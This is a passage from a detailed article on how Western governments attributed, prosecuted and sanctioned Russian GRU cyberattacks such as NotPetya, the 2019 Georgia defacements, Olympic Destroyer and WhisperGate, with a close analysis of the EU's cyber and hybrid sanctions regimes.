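These four losses add up to about $1.2 billion, an eighth of the White House estimate. The rest would have to come from hundreds of other victims, above all in Ukraine. NotPetya hit Ukraine hardest, but the best-documented figures leave it out. Axios reported the security company ESET's estimate that 80% of the damage was there, although an antivirus company can count infected computers far more easily than lost money.

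Other official figures should be used with caution. In February 2018 Britain put the cost to organisations across Europe at hundreds of millions of pounds, and the Australian Government's *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia* put the damage to international businesses at hundreds of millions of dollars. A month later the US Treasury put the damage at billions of dollars. In 2022 the US State Department put the cost to American organisations as a whole at nearly $1 billion, although prosecutors had used that figure for just three victims. Insurers and some victims later fought in court over who should pay.

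### The statements of February 2018 and the sanctions of March

Britain made the first announcement on 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Its National Cyber Security Centre assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers judged from that assessment and "the broader context" that the Kremlin, Russia's political leadership, was responsible. Under international law, the finding against the military was already enough to make Russia responsible, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces.

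The White House followed within hours and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Segal's *Cyber Week in Review* (2018) lists six governments that accused Russia that week: the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Denmark. The Kremlin "categorically" denied the charge and called it "Russophobic", according to DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018).

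London and Washington both blamed the Russian military that day but did not name the GRU. A table that the British government published in 2020 dates its exposure of NotPetya as the GRU's work to February 2018, but the original announcement does not mention the GRU. Working out how quickly governments identified the GRU therefore requires checking the original statements, not just such tables.

The White House also promised "international consequences". A national security official, asked what these would be, said, "We are not going to forecast our moves," according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). Four weeks later, on 15 March, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections* announced sanctions on five organisations and 19 people and gave NotPetya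 as one reason.

Most of that list had nothing to do with NotPetya. Three of the organisations and 13 of the people belonged to or supported the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 election. The others were the GRU, the FSB and six senior GRU officials. The Treasury did not list anyone for writing or releasing the malware.

The promised consequences mostly repeated a penalty already in force against the GRU, which had carried out the attack. The United States had sanctioned the GRU and four of the six officials on 28 December 2016, so only Sergei Afanasyev and Grigoriy Molchanov were new to the list. The Treasury now relied on a second law as well, the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017, but the GRU's assets within American reach were already frozen.

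The first American sanctions on the GRU, imposed in 2016, did not prevent NotPetya six months later. This is only limited evidence about whether sanctions deter sabotage, because GRU commanders could have seen the 2016 measures as a response to meddling in an American election, unrelated to their operations in Ukraine.

### The attack on Georgia

On 28 October 2019 the unit attacked Georgia, a former Soviet republic that had fought a war with Russia in 2008. The officers broke into the systems of a company that hosted Georgian websites and defaced about 15,000 of them, including government, court, media and business sites. Many of the defaced home pages showed a picture of a former president known for resisting Russian influence, with the caption "I'll be back". The attack also interrupted television broadcasts.

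This time governments took less than four months to respond. On 20 February 2020 a Georgian foreign ministry spokesman blamed the GRU, citing the country's own investigation and information from partners, according to RFE/RL's *Tbilisi And Washington Blame Russia For October Cyberattack On Georgian Websites* (2020). The United States, Britain and Canada made matching statements the same day. Because Georgia had gathered part of the evidence itself, the accusation was harder to present as a Western invention.

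The governments were also more specific than they had been over NotPetya. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo named Unit 74455 and Sandworm in his statement, reproduced in 1TV's *Mike Pompeo*. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Russia blamed in '19 cyber hit* (2020) reported that this was the first time Washington had tied the Sandworm hackers to the GRU, and described the joint announcement about Georgia as an effort to deter Moscow from interfering in that year's US presidential election.

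The governments agreed on who was responsible but not on the extent of the damage. Pompeo cited several thousand affected websites and at least two television stations. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada condemns Russia’s malicious cyber-activity targeting Georgia* (2020) puts the number of sites at more than 15,000, close to the figure American prosecutors later used.

The UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020) called the Georgia attack the GRU's first significant use of disruptive or destructive hacking since late 2017. This could mislead anyone judging whether the measures of 2018 had worked, because it implies a two-year pause that spanned the statements, the sanctions and both indictments. Eight months later, Britain blamed the same unit for the wiper released at the Winter Olympics in February 2018. At the time of the Georgia announcement, British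 officials may not yet have settled who was behind the Olympics attack, or may not have been ready to say so. Counting that attack, the pause lasted about twenty months and began six days before the NotPetya statements.

### Six officers charged in Pittsburgh

A grand jury in Pittsburgh returned the indictment on 15 October 2020, and the Justice Department announced it on 19 October, two weeks before the presidential election. It stayed under seal for only four days, which left little time to arrest an officer travelling abroad, so prosecutors had probably planned to publicize it from the start.

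Prosecutors charged Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov, Anatoliy Kovalev, Artem Ochichenko and Petr Pliskin, who were between 27 and 35 years old. Andrienko, Detistov, Frolov and Pliskin allegedly wrote parts of NotPetya. Andrienko and Pliskin also worked on Olympic Destroyer, the wiper used at the Winter Olympics, and Frolov on KillDisk, a wiper used in Ukraine. Kovalev and Ochichenko mostly sent phishing emails. Pliskin led a team of developers, but prosecutors did not charge any of the commanders who would have ordered the attacks. Colonel Osadchuk, the unit's commander in 2016, had been charged in July 2018 but was not charged this time.

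All six face the same seven counts, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) lists with their penalties:

| Charge | Counts | Sentence per count |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit computer fraud and abuse | 1 | Up to 5 years |
| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud | 1 | Up to 20 years |
| Wire fraud | 2 | Up to 20 years |
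| Intentional damage to protected computers | 1 | Up to 10 years |
| Aggravated identity theft | 2 | 2 years, mandatory |

Prosecutors also alleged that the officers had registered internet addresses under false names, which would raise several of these penalties. The maximum for wire fraud would become 27 years.

The damage count covers the sabotage itself. It relies on the damaging-code provision of section 1030, the computer-crime statute also used in 2018. Prosecutors alleged financial loss above the legal threshold of $5,000, interference with medical care, a threat to public safety and damage to at least ten computers. Heritage Valley lost far less than FedEx or the drug maker, but it mattered most to the case because the alleged medical harm was to its patients and its location gave prosecutors in Pittsburgh a local connection. The ordinary maximum sentence for the damage count is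 half that for wire fraud, so American law allowed a harsher sentence for the operation's deception than for its destruction.

The grand jury accused the officers of attacks between November 2015 and October 2019. The earliest were the two Ukrainian power cuts. A lesser-known attack between them, on 6 December 2016, hit Ukraine's finance ministry and treasury as they prepared end-of-year pension payments, and blocked about 150,000 electronic transactions. Frolov and others had designed the wiper used in that attack so that it could draw the mask of "fsociety", a group of hackers in the American television series "Mr. Robot", on victims' screens.

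The case also covers spying. In April and May 2017 the unit allegedly sent phishing emails to more than 100 people connected with Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, French politics or local government. The grand jury alleged that an account run by the GRU offered campaign documents to people in France, but attributed the leak itself to "unidentified individuals".

The Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, take up the largest part of the indictment. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony, the officers released malware called Olympic Destroyer on the networks of the organisers and a company that provided their computer systems. They had written it to resemble malware used by North Korean hackers. Staff limited the disruption by isolating the malware and replacing the affected machines. Shortly after the release, the officers logged in to a server in Moscow to look for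 news of the attack.

Prosecutors described the campaign as a response to the ban on Russia competing under its own flag, which the International Olympic Committee imposed on 5 December 2017 over state-run doping. But they also said preparations for the phishing began in early November, a month before the ban. The officers may have expected the ban, since investigators had been publishing evidence of the doping since 2015, or the GRU may have intended to target the Games anyway.

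The investigators had help from Britain's intelligence services, from Ukraine, Georgia, South Korea and New Zealand, and from Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. Some companies also disabled accounts the hackers used. As in 2018, the grand jury gave details that suggest investigators could observe individual officers closely. It alleged, for example, that Andrienko and Pliskin celebrated after releasing NotPetya. Prosecutors again did not explain how they got this information.

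Prosecutors also accused Kovalev of running phishing campaigns, apparently for personal profit, against targets including large Russian property companies and car dealers. An officer in Moscow might have more reason to fear his superiors finding out about this than to fear an American arrest warrant.

### From attack to answer

Public responses to Unit 74455's attacks often came years later. The British dates in the table come from the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020), a statement issued on the day of the American charges. The numbers in brackets are months since the attack.

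| Attack | Date | British attribution | US charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid | December 2015 | February 2020 (50) | October 2020 (58) |
| Kyiv power grid | December 2016 | February 2020 (38) | October 2020 (46) |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | February 2018 (8), as the Russian military | October 2020 (40) |
| BadRabbit | October 2017 | October 2018 (12) | Not in this indictment |
| Winter Olympics | February 2018 | October 2020 (32) | October 2020 (32) |
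| Georgia | October 2019 | February 2020 (4) | October 2020 (12) |

BadRabbit was ransomware that disrupted the Kyiv metro and Odessa airport, as well as Russia's own central bank.

When the unit released NotPetya, it had cut power in Ukraine twice, and Britain had not publicly blamed it for either attack. Its officers had little reason to expect a Western response to another attack on Ukraine. The West responded because NotPetya did so much damage in Western countries, which the officers may not have expected.

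### What the unit did after the measures of 2018

The charges cover conduct up to October 2019, so they describe some of what the unit did after governments had begun to penalise the GRU. On 5 April 2018, three weeks after the Treasury sanctions, Kovalev allegedly created an email account that imitated a German weekly newspaper and used it to send messages about the "Incident in Salisbury" to about 60 addresses at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. This British government laboratory had just identified the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal.

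The next day the unit sent about 39 emails to the OPCW, posing as British journalists with information about the poisoning. Someone at the OPCW replied that the information should go to the British authorities and gave three addresses. The officers sent phishing emails to those addresses too. Four days later, the team that the Dutch would catch outside the OPCW flew to Amsterdam.

The later acts are more serious because they followed both indictments of 2018. On 31 July and 1 August 2019, a year after prosecutors had charged the unit's commander, Ochichenko allegedly probed the website of Georgia's parliament and tried to break into its network. The large attack on Georgia came that October. By then the GRU had been under sanctions for almost three years, and six governments had publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya.

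Kovalev is the only man charged in both 2018 and 2020, but the second indictment does not show that the first failed to stop him. The charges of July 2018 concerned the hacking of American election offices in 2016. The latest act the grand jury attributed to him personally in 2020 took place in April 2018, three months before he was first charged. He may have continued hacking after that. The only officer the second indictment names for the attack on Georgia is Ochichenko, who had not been charged before.

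The measures of 2018 therefore did not stop the unit from carrying out sabotage. It is harder to say whether they led it to do less. Prosecutors did not charge its officers with any destructive attack carried out between the Olympics in February 2018 and the attack on Georgia. The Georgian attack was also mild by the unit's standards. It defaced websites and interrupted broadcasts, but did not spread around the world.

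The quiet period could be a sign that deterrence made the unit more cautious. But an indictment covers only what prosecutors can prove and are willing to reveal, so the unit may have been more active than it appears. NotPetya had also damaged Russian businesses, which gave the GRU its own reason to avoid a repeat. If the unit did become more careful, those losses could explain the change at least as well as Western statements.

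### The Tokyo Games and a $10 million reward

On 19 October 2020, the day of the American announcement, Britain accused the GRU of reconnaissance against the Tokyo Olympics, which the organisers had postponed from that summer because of the pandemic. British officials said the GRU had targeted the organisers, sponsors and logistics services before the postponement, but gave no exact dates and did not accuse it of damaging anything. According to the American indictment, the officers inside the Pyeongchang contractor's network had already opened a file called "Tokyo 2020 environments overview" in January 2018.

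This was a different use of attribution, because it came before any sabotage and gave the organisers nine months to prepare. The Games took place in 2021 with no publicly known repeat of the attack on the opening ceremony. Britain would have wanted that result, but it does not show that exposure stopped an attack. Better defences could have prevented one, or the GRU may never have planned to go beyond reconnaissance.

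British officials also pointed to asset freezes and travel bans that the EU had imposed that July, when it listed the unit itself.

On 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information on the six officers through Rewards for Justice, a programme that pays for tips about terrorists and foreign hackers. It sought information leading to "the identification or location" of people who attack American infrastructure for a foreign government, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Prosecutors had already identified the six and published their photographs, so information on their location was more useful. A reward also gives colleagues and acquaintances a reason to betray them, which might make even an officer who never leaves Russia warier of the people around him.

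### Unit 74455's attacks since 2020

Since the indictment, the unit's best-known destructive operations have come in 2022 or later. Most of the attributions come from security companies and Ukrainian agencies. ESET and CERT-UA, Ukraine's government computer emergency team, jointly reported the attempted power cut of April 2022. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, attributed the October 2022 power cut to the unit, and Microsoft attributed ransomware used against transport companies to it. CERT-UA reported the intrusions of March 2024, and ESET reported the wiper attacks of 2025.

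| Date | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | A Ukrainian power company | Attempt to cut power with a new version of Industroyer, the malware used in Kyiv in 2016; defenders stopped it |
| October 2022 | The Ukrainian power grid | Power cut during a wave of Russian missile strikes, followed by a wiper |
| October 2022 | Transport and logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland | Ransomware called Prestige |
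| December 2023 | Kyivstar, a Ukrainian telephone company | Nationwide outage, which Ukraine's security service blamed on the unit |
| March 2024 | About 20 Ukrainian energy, water and heating suppliers | Intrusions in preparation for sabotage |
| June and September 2025 | Ukrainian government bodies and energy, logistics and grain companies | Wipers |

The April 2022 attempt came less than three weeks before the reward offer. The table excludes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system because Britain and the EU blamed it on the FSB's Centre 16, although ESET had first linked it to Sandworm.

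The gap between October 2019 and early 2022 began a year before the charges, so the indictment does not explain why it started. The war then changed the unit's purpose. A service that was helping to bombard Ukraine had little reason to spare the country's power grid for fear of more arrest warrants. The Polish transport companies are the only victims in the table in a NATO country. Unlike NotPetya, Prestige did not spread from them around the world. The unit may have wanted to avoid a wider confrontation, or simply chosen a weapon it could control.

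## The EU's cyber sanctions

When the Dutch exposed the GRU team in October 2018, the European Union had no sanctions designed for hackers. Its governments had agreed in June 2017 on a "Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox", a set of joint responses to cyberattacks that could include sanctions, but they had not created a legal framework for imposing them. Two weeks after the Dutch press conference, EU leaders called for one. EUR-Lex's official summary of the resulting laws, *EU restrictive measures against cyber-attacks*, links that call to the attack on the OPCW. The Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, adopted the new regime on 17 May 2019 and first used it on 30 July 2020.

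The regime consists of two laws from the Council of the EU that share the same definitions. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019) requires member states to keep listed people out and freeze their assets. *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) makes the freeze binding on banks, companies and citizens throughout the EU without further national law, although each member state sets its own penalties for breaches.

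### Which attacks qualify

The regime covers unauthorised access to information systems, interference with systems or data, and interception of data. Interference includes stealing data, so the Council can impose sanctions for spying as well as sabotage. Its 2020 sanctions covered spying cases including the attempted hack of the OPCW and the hacking of the German parliament.

An attack must also threaten the EU or a member state from outside. It meets this condition if it starts outside the EU, uses servers there, or is carried out by people who are based outside the EU or take orders from someone who is. The men in the hired Citroën attacked the OPCW from a car park next door, inside the EU, but their attack met the condition because they worked for a service in Moscow.

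Finally, the attack must have a "significant effect", or a potentially significant one if it failed. American prosecutors had to allege losses above $5,000 for their damage charge over NotPetya. The Council set no such minimum. It listed seven factors, any of which can count:

- the scope, scale, impact or severity of the disruption
- the number of people or organisations affected
- the number of member states concerned
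- the economic loss
- the economic benefit to the attacker
- the amount or nature of the stolen data, or the scale of the breach
- the nature of any commercially sensitive data the attacker reached

Neither law ranks these factors or sets a threshold for any of them, so ministers have wide discretion. They could find a small theft from a defence ministry significant because of what the thieves took, or a shallow break-in at thousands of firms significant because of the number of victims.

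The protected systems include critical infrastructure, such as undersea cables and satellites, and essential services, such as energy, transport, banking, health care and drinking water. They also include state functions such as defence, elections and diplomacy, classified information, and the work of government emergency response teams. The list extends to "any other sector which is essential to the Member State concerned", which could matter if the victim were an AI developer. A separate clause covers the EU's own institutions, delegations and missions.

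The Council can also impose sanctions over attacks on countries outside the EU and on international organisations, if it considers this necessary for the EU's foreign policy aims. Ukraine is not a member state, so the Council used this provision to sanction the GRU for the power cuts there.

### How a name gets onto the list

The Council can list people and organisations responsible for an attack, and those who supported it with money, technology or equipment. It can also list anyone "otherwise involved", for example by planning, directing or encouraging the attack, or by making it easier through a failure to act. The widest category covers associates of any of these people or organisations. In the first round of listings, the Council sanctioned a Chinese man, Gao Qiang, partly because he had worked for a company it listed the same day for supporting hackers.

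A member state or the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, proposes a name for the sanctions list. The Council must agree unanimously, so any one government can block a listing. After approving a listing, the Council publishes its reasons and gives the person a chance to respond. It must review the whole list at least every 12 months, and the sanctions lapse unless it renews them. According to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*, the current listings run until 18 May 2027 and the legal framework until 18 May 2028.

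Listed people can also challenge their listing before the EU's General Court. The Council of the EU reminded them of this in its *Notice for the attention of the natural and legal persons* (2026), published after that year's review, and gave them until 15 January 2027 to ask it to reconsider. The EU treaties prevent judges from reviewing most foreign policy but make an exception for sanctions on individuals. In the Kadi case of 2013, which concerned a Saudi businessman accused of financing terrorism, the EU's highest court held that judges must check whether a listing has a solid enough factual basis. If the authorities withhold evidence, the judges must decide on the evidence they have seen. A government whose best evidence is an intercepted conversation may therefore hesitate to propose a listing that it might have to help defend in court.

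### Sanctions on officers without a finding against Russia

The preamble to the *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (Council of the EU, 2019), in the text that went to ministers, separates sanctions from public attribution. It states that imposing sanctions "does not amount to" holding a foreign state responsible. Attribution remains "a sovereign political decision" that each member state makes for itself.

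In July 2020 the Council sanctioned the GRU's Unit 74455 and declared it responsible for NotPetya. The Council was deciding whom to sanction under EU law. It did not rule on whether Russia had broken its international obligations, and no member state had to conclude that it had. Still, anyone who accepts the Council's facts has most of what they need to blame Russia, because a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces.

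Separating sanctions from the attribution of blame to a state makes unanimity easier to reach, since a government reluctant to accuse Moscow can still agree to freeze an officer's assets. It also makes the listing a weaker message. EU governments issue a separate statement when they want to blame a state openly. In July 2026, the High Representative blamed the FSB's Centre 16 in one document while the Council imposed sanctions in others, and the EEAS described the listings as coming "alongside" the attribution.

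### July 2020: the Hague team and Unit 74455

The first round of sanctions covered six people and three organisations, and only five of the nine belonged to the GRU. The others were two Chinese men and a Chinese company linked to hacks of multinational firms, and a North Korean company linked to WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017.

The GRU names on the list were Unit 74455 and the four men caught outside the OPCW. For each man, the Council argued that a successful break-in would have compromised the organisation's network and its investigations. The entries differed mainly in the men's jobs. The Council described Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov as "cyber-operators", and Alexey Minin and Oleg Sotnikov as officers providing human intelligence support. All four received the same penalty, for an attack that had caused no damage. The Council did not mention their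 earlier operations in Rio de Janeiro, Lausanne or Kuala Lumpur.

The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions on the GRU for sabotage when it listed Unit 74455 for NotPetya and the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016. In its published reasons, which closely follow the legal factors, the EU said that NotPetya had made data inaccessible at companies in the EU and elsewhere and had caused "significant economic loss", and that the attacks on the grid had switched off parts of it in winter.

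The Council named the unit but none of the officers who had written or released the malware. American prosecutors charged six of them less than three months later, and by November 2026 the EU had added none of the six to its cyber list. Serebriakov, who reportedly took command of the unit in 2022, is listed only for what he did in The Hague.

### October 2020: the German parliament

On 22 October 2020 the Council listed Unit 26165 and two officers over the hacking of the Bundestag, the German parliament, in April and May 2015. The attack affected the parliament's computer systems for several days. The hackers stole a large amount of data and got into the email accounts of several members, including Angela Merkel, then chancellor.

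One of the two was Dmitry Badin, an officer in the unit, who was 24 at the time of the attack. American prosecutors had charged him twice in 2018 over other operations.

The other was Igor Kostyukov, the head of the GRU. The Council held him responsible for Unit 26165's attacks, including those on the Bundestag and the OPCW, because the unit was under his command. But he became head only in November 2018, after both attacks. The Council noted that he had previously been first deputy head but did not allege that he had ordered either one.

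Listing a commander suits the aim of deterrence, but listing Kostyukov had little practical effect because the EU had already frozen his assets and banned him from entering the bloc. It did so in January 2019, under its chemical weapons sanctions, over the Salisbury poisoning.

### The delay between attack and listing

The table shows the time between each attack and the EU's listing. The last row covers three officers of Unit 29155, whom the Council sanctioned for stealing documents from Estonian ministries.

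| Attack | Date | EU cyber listing | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| German parliament | April–May 2015 | October 2020 | 65 |
| Ukrainian power grid | December 2015 | July 2020 | 55 |
| Kyiv power grid | December 2016 | July 2020 | 43 |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | July 2020 | 37 |
| OPCW | April 2018 | July 2020 | 27 |
| Estonian ministries | 2020 | January 2025 | 49–60 |

The first five delays make the procedure look slower than it is, because the attacks took place before the regime existed. In the OPCW case, the Dutch had the men's names, passports and equipment on the afternoon they caught them, so a shortage of evidence cannot explain much of the delay. The EU took 13 months to create the regime and another 14 to use it. American prosecutors, who already had the laws they needed, charged the same men within six months.

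Estonia is a fairer test because the regime was in force throughout 2020, yet a listing still took at least four years. Investigators may have needed much of that time to identify the officers, and the dates alone do not show how long the Council spent on the case once it had their names.

The EU sanctioned Unit 74455 for NotPetya before the United States charged the officers who had allegedly written the malware.

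### The totals from 2020 to 2026

The Council of the EU added nobody to the cyber sanctions list between October 2020 and June 2024, and its *Timeline* records only renewals of the regime in that period. During those years Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the EU condemned Russia for an attack on the satellite network KA-SAT. More than two-thirds of the people now on the list were added after this gap.

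| Date | Added: people | Added: organisations | Total: people | Total: organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2020 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 22 October 2020 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 June 2024 | 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| 27 January 2025 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| 16 March 2026 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 7 |
| 13 July 2026 | 8 | 4 | 27 | 11 |
| 16 November 2026 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 12 |

The six people added in June 2024 included, for the first time, criminals who had used ransomware against hospitals and banks. Two others belonged to Callisto, a hacking group that EU Reporter's *Six people sanctioned for cyber attacks against EU member states and Ukraine* describes as officers of Russian military intelligence (the GRU). Britain and the United States, however, had attributed the group to the FSB six months earlier. The EU next listed the three officers over the Estonia cyberattacks, bringing the total to 17 people and four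 organisations, according to EUbusiness' *EU adds GRU officers to Russia sanctions for Estonia cyberattacks* (2025).

In March 2026, the EU added two Chinese companies, the two founders of one of them, and an Iranian company to its cyber sanctions list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted restrictive measures against entities* (2026). None of these listings was related to Russia.

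In July 2026, the Council of the EU added eight people and four organisations to its cyber sanctions list, bringing the number of people listed from 19 to 27. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) numbers the new people 20 to 27 and the new organisations 8 to 11. The Council's announcement and its timeline of cyber sanctions also give four organisations, but they give nine people because they include Ivan Kasyanenko, a senior GRU commander. The Brussels Times' *EU targets Russian-linked cyber attackers, asset freezes coordinated with UK* reports that the Council listed him separately, under the EU's regime for Russia's "destabilising activities". A notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1710* (2026), confirms that one person was added to that other list under a different regulation.

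Announcements in November 2026 again mixed the two regimes. Vlădescu (2026), in *UE sancționează grupul de hackeri pro-ruși NoName057(16)*, counted 31 new names, almost all connected with propaganda, and noted that the Council had separately put the hacker group NoName057(16) on the cyber list. That addition raises the number of listed organisations from 11 to 12, which matches the total of 27 people and 12 organisations in Freedom Bunker's *EU Hits 30 More People With Sanctions* (2026).

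Eleven of the 27 people are GRU officers: the four from The Hague, Badin, Kostyukov and five from Unit 29155. Units 26165 and 74455 are the only GRU units among the 12 organisations, because the Council sanctioned Unit 29155 itself under the newer regime. That regime dates from October 2024 but covered 111 people by November 2026. It may cover so many partly because many of its targets are broadcasters and bloggers, whose conduct is public, whereas the evidence against hackers is often secret.

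### What the listings can achieve

An asset freeze in Europe has little effect on officers who live and bank in Russia. In July 2026, six years after listing Unit 74455, the Council wrote that the unit "remains active in carrying out cyber-attacks against the Union or its Member States", which suggests that the freeze achieved little by itself.

The sanctions should be more useful against the unit's supplies, since the ban on providing economic resources ought to cover servers such as the one in France that the unit used to spread NotPetya. But GRU officers routinely give false names, and a company is not liable if it did not know and had no reasonable cause to suspect that it was breaking the rules. The ban therefore works best against suppliers that operate openly. ML.Cloud, one of the companies listed in July 2026, provided infrastructure for a Russian hosting firm used by ransomware gangs.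 It was registered in Riga, where the authorities can enforce an asset freeze.

The procedure has its own weaknesses, starting with the need for every member government to consent to each listing and renewal. The EU also has no spy service to collect evidence, so it depends on what member states and partners will share. The Dutch caught the OPCW team themselves and had published much of their evidence before the Council acted, but few cases offer evidence that is so easy to use. If the only proof comes from a source inside the GRU, the country that runs the source may prefer to leave the officer off the list.

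Defenders of the regime can reply that unanimity is also its main strength. A listing commits all the member states, including those with closer ties to Moscow, to the same account of who carried out an attack. The Council's 2019 decision also instructs the EU to encourage other countries to adopt similar measures. In May 2026 eight countries outside the EU, among them Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina, aligned themselves with that year's renewal, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026). But governments that agree to sanction an officer have not formally agreed to blame Russia.

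The common position has a more practical effect at the border. A single government can block a listing, but it cannot freely admit a person once he is listed. To admit him for a political meeting, for example, it must notify the other governments, any of which can object within two working days. If one does, the exemption needs a qualified majority, a weighted vote of the member states. The ban does not override a country's duties as host of an international organisation, so the Netherlands might in principle have to admit a listed officer whom Russia sent to the OPCW as a delegate. The four men from The Hague have been barred from most other travel to any EU country under their own names since July 2020. The ban deters the GRU from sabotage less directly than it serves the Dutch defence minister's aim, stated in 2018, of making it harder for the men to work abroad.

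## Charges and sanctions against Unit 29155 and the whole GRU, 2024 to 2025

On 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers from the GRU's Unit 29155 released the WhisperGate wiper on Ukrainian government networks. Western governments did not publicly blame the unit for the attack until September 2024. Within fifteen months, American prosecutors had charged five of the unit's officers, the EU had sanctioned the unit and six of its hackers, and Britain had sanctioned first the unit and then the whole GRU.

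### The WhisperGate attack

WhisperGate imitated ransomware, as NotPetya had, but was designed to destroy the infected computer and its data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged*, the officers attacked dozens of Ukrainian government bodies. The named victims include the treasury, the energy ministry, the emergency service, the forestry agency and the Motor Insurance Bureau. Prosecutors stressed that some targets had no military role.

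The officers also stole data, including patients' health records, and defaced government websites with a message telling Ukrainians to "be afraid and expect the worst". They offered the data for sale the same day. Prosecutors said the aim was to make citizens worry about the safety of government systems and their personal data. William DelBagno, who led the FBI's Baltimore office, said the attack could be considered Russia's first shot in the war, according to the Associated Press' *US widens indictment of Russians in 'WhisperGate' conspiracy* (2024).

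The Justice Department alleged that from August 2021 the officers probed computers in 26 NATO countries, including the United States, for weaknesses. Probing can prepare for sabotage, but prosecutors described destruction only in Ukraine. The Associated Press described the attacks more broadly, as aimed at destroying computer systems in both Ukraine and those NATO countries.

Later in 2022 the officers allegedly hacked the transport infrastructure of a Central European country that was supporting Ukraine. The Justice Department dates this to October, while *Five Russian GRU Officers And One Civilian Charged*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, gives August. Both dates are after May 2022, when the United States and its allies blamed the Russian military for WhisperGate. That statement, which did not name the unit, did not stop it.

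### The charges and rewards of 2024

In June 2024, American prosecutors charged only Amin Stigal, a civilian, with conspiracy to commit computer intrusion, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged for Conspiring with Russian Military Intelligence*. On 5 September, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaced the first and added five officers of Unit 29155 and a second charge, conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

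The most senior of the five was Colonel Yuriy Denisov, who allegedly commanded the unit's cyber operations. The others, Vladislav Borovkov, Denis Denisenko, Dmitriy Goloshubov and Nikolay Korchagin, were lieutenants. Prosecutors, who had charged no commanders in the 2020 Sandworm case, charged Denisov but not the commander of the whole unit.

Prosecutors had brought a separate charge of damaging computers over NotPetya, but they did not do so over WhisperGate. NotPetya had crippled hospitals in Pennsylvania, whereas the WhisperGate victims they named were all in Ukraine. A conspiracy charge punishes an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors have less need to prove what happened to each computer in Kyiv. They tied the case to the United States by alleging that the officers used an American company's services to distribute the malware, and used the same infrastructure to probe a federal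 agency in Maryland between August 2021 and February 2022.

The Justice Department described a reward of up to $10 million for information on any of the defendants, while The Moscow Times (2024) reported a combined $60 million, which would be $10 million for each of the six. The investigative journalist Christo Grozev wrote that day that the officers were "all familiar faces to us". For people who follow the GRU closely, the indictment therefore mainly added an arrest warrant and an official account of what each man had done.

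### Publishing methods and naming people

On the same day, the FBI and 12 partner agencies, from nine countries in all, published a technical advisory on the unit's hacking. The Americans called the joint effort Operation Toy Soldier. The advisory mainly covered the hackers' techniques and "indicators of compromise", the traces that an intruder leaves in a network (CISA, 2024). The FBI, CISA and NSA supplied the indicators as files that security software can read, and matched the techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how hackers work.

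An indictment and an advisory both expose an operation, but an indictment restricts only the people it names. Korchagin will risk arrest when he travels, even after leaving the unit or changing all his tools, but the charges against him do not protect hospitals from his replacement. A published server address or malware sample can help defenders block anyone who uses it, including officers whom nobody has identified, and they can act on it the same day without help from a court or a foreign police force. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Cyber Advisory TLP Clear* (2024) passed the warning on to American hospitals.

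Technical details go out of date much faster than names. A unit can rent a new server in minutes and rewrite a program in weeks, though it takes longer to change how its people choose targets and move through a network. The GRU also learns from publication what investigators have found. By September 2024 WhisperGate was 32 months old, so its indicators were probably more useful for finding old break-ins in stored logs than for blocking new ones. Descriptions of the unit's techniques would have stayed useful for longer.

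### An EU regime aimed at Russia

On 27 June 2024 EU leaders called for sanctions against "hybrid" threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks. Ministers adopted the legal framework on 8 October and first used it on 16 December, moving much faster than they had on cyber sanctions.

The new regime, set out in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024), covers eight kinds of conduct, including obstructing elections, violence against critics of Russia, manipulating information and using migrants to put pressure on a country. The provision most relevant to GRU sabotage covers damaging or interfering with critical infrastructure, whether by physical sabotage or by hacking. It also covers action against "economic activities or services of public interest", a phrase broad enough to include many private companies.

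Under this regime, the Council must find that the conduct undermines or threatens democracy, the rule of law, stability, security or a country's independence. An attack does not need to have a significant effect, as it does under the 2019 cyber regime. The Council can also list people who support or are associated with those responsible.

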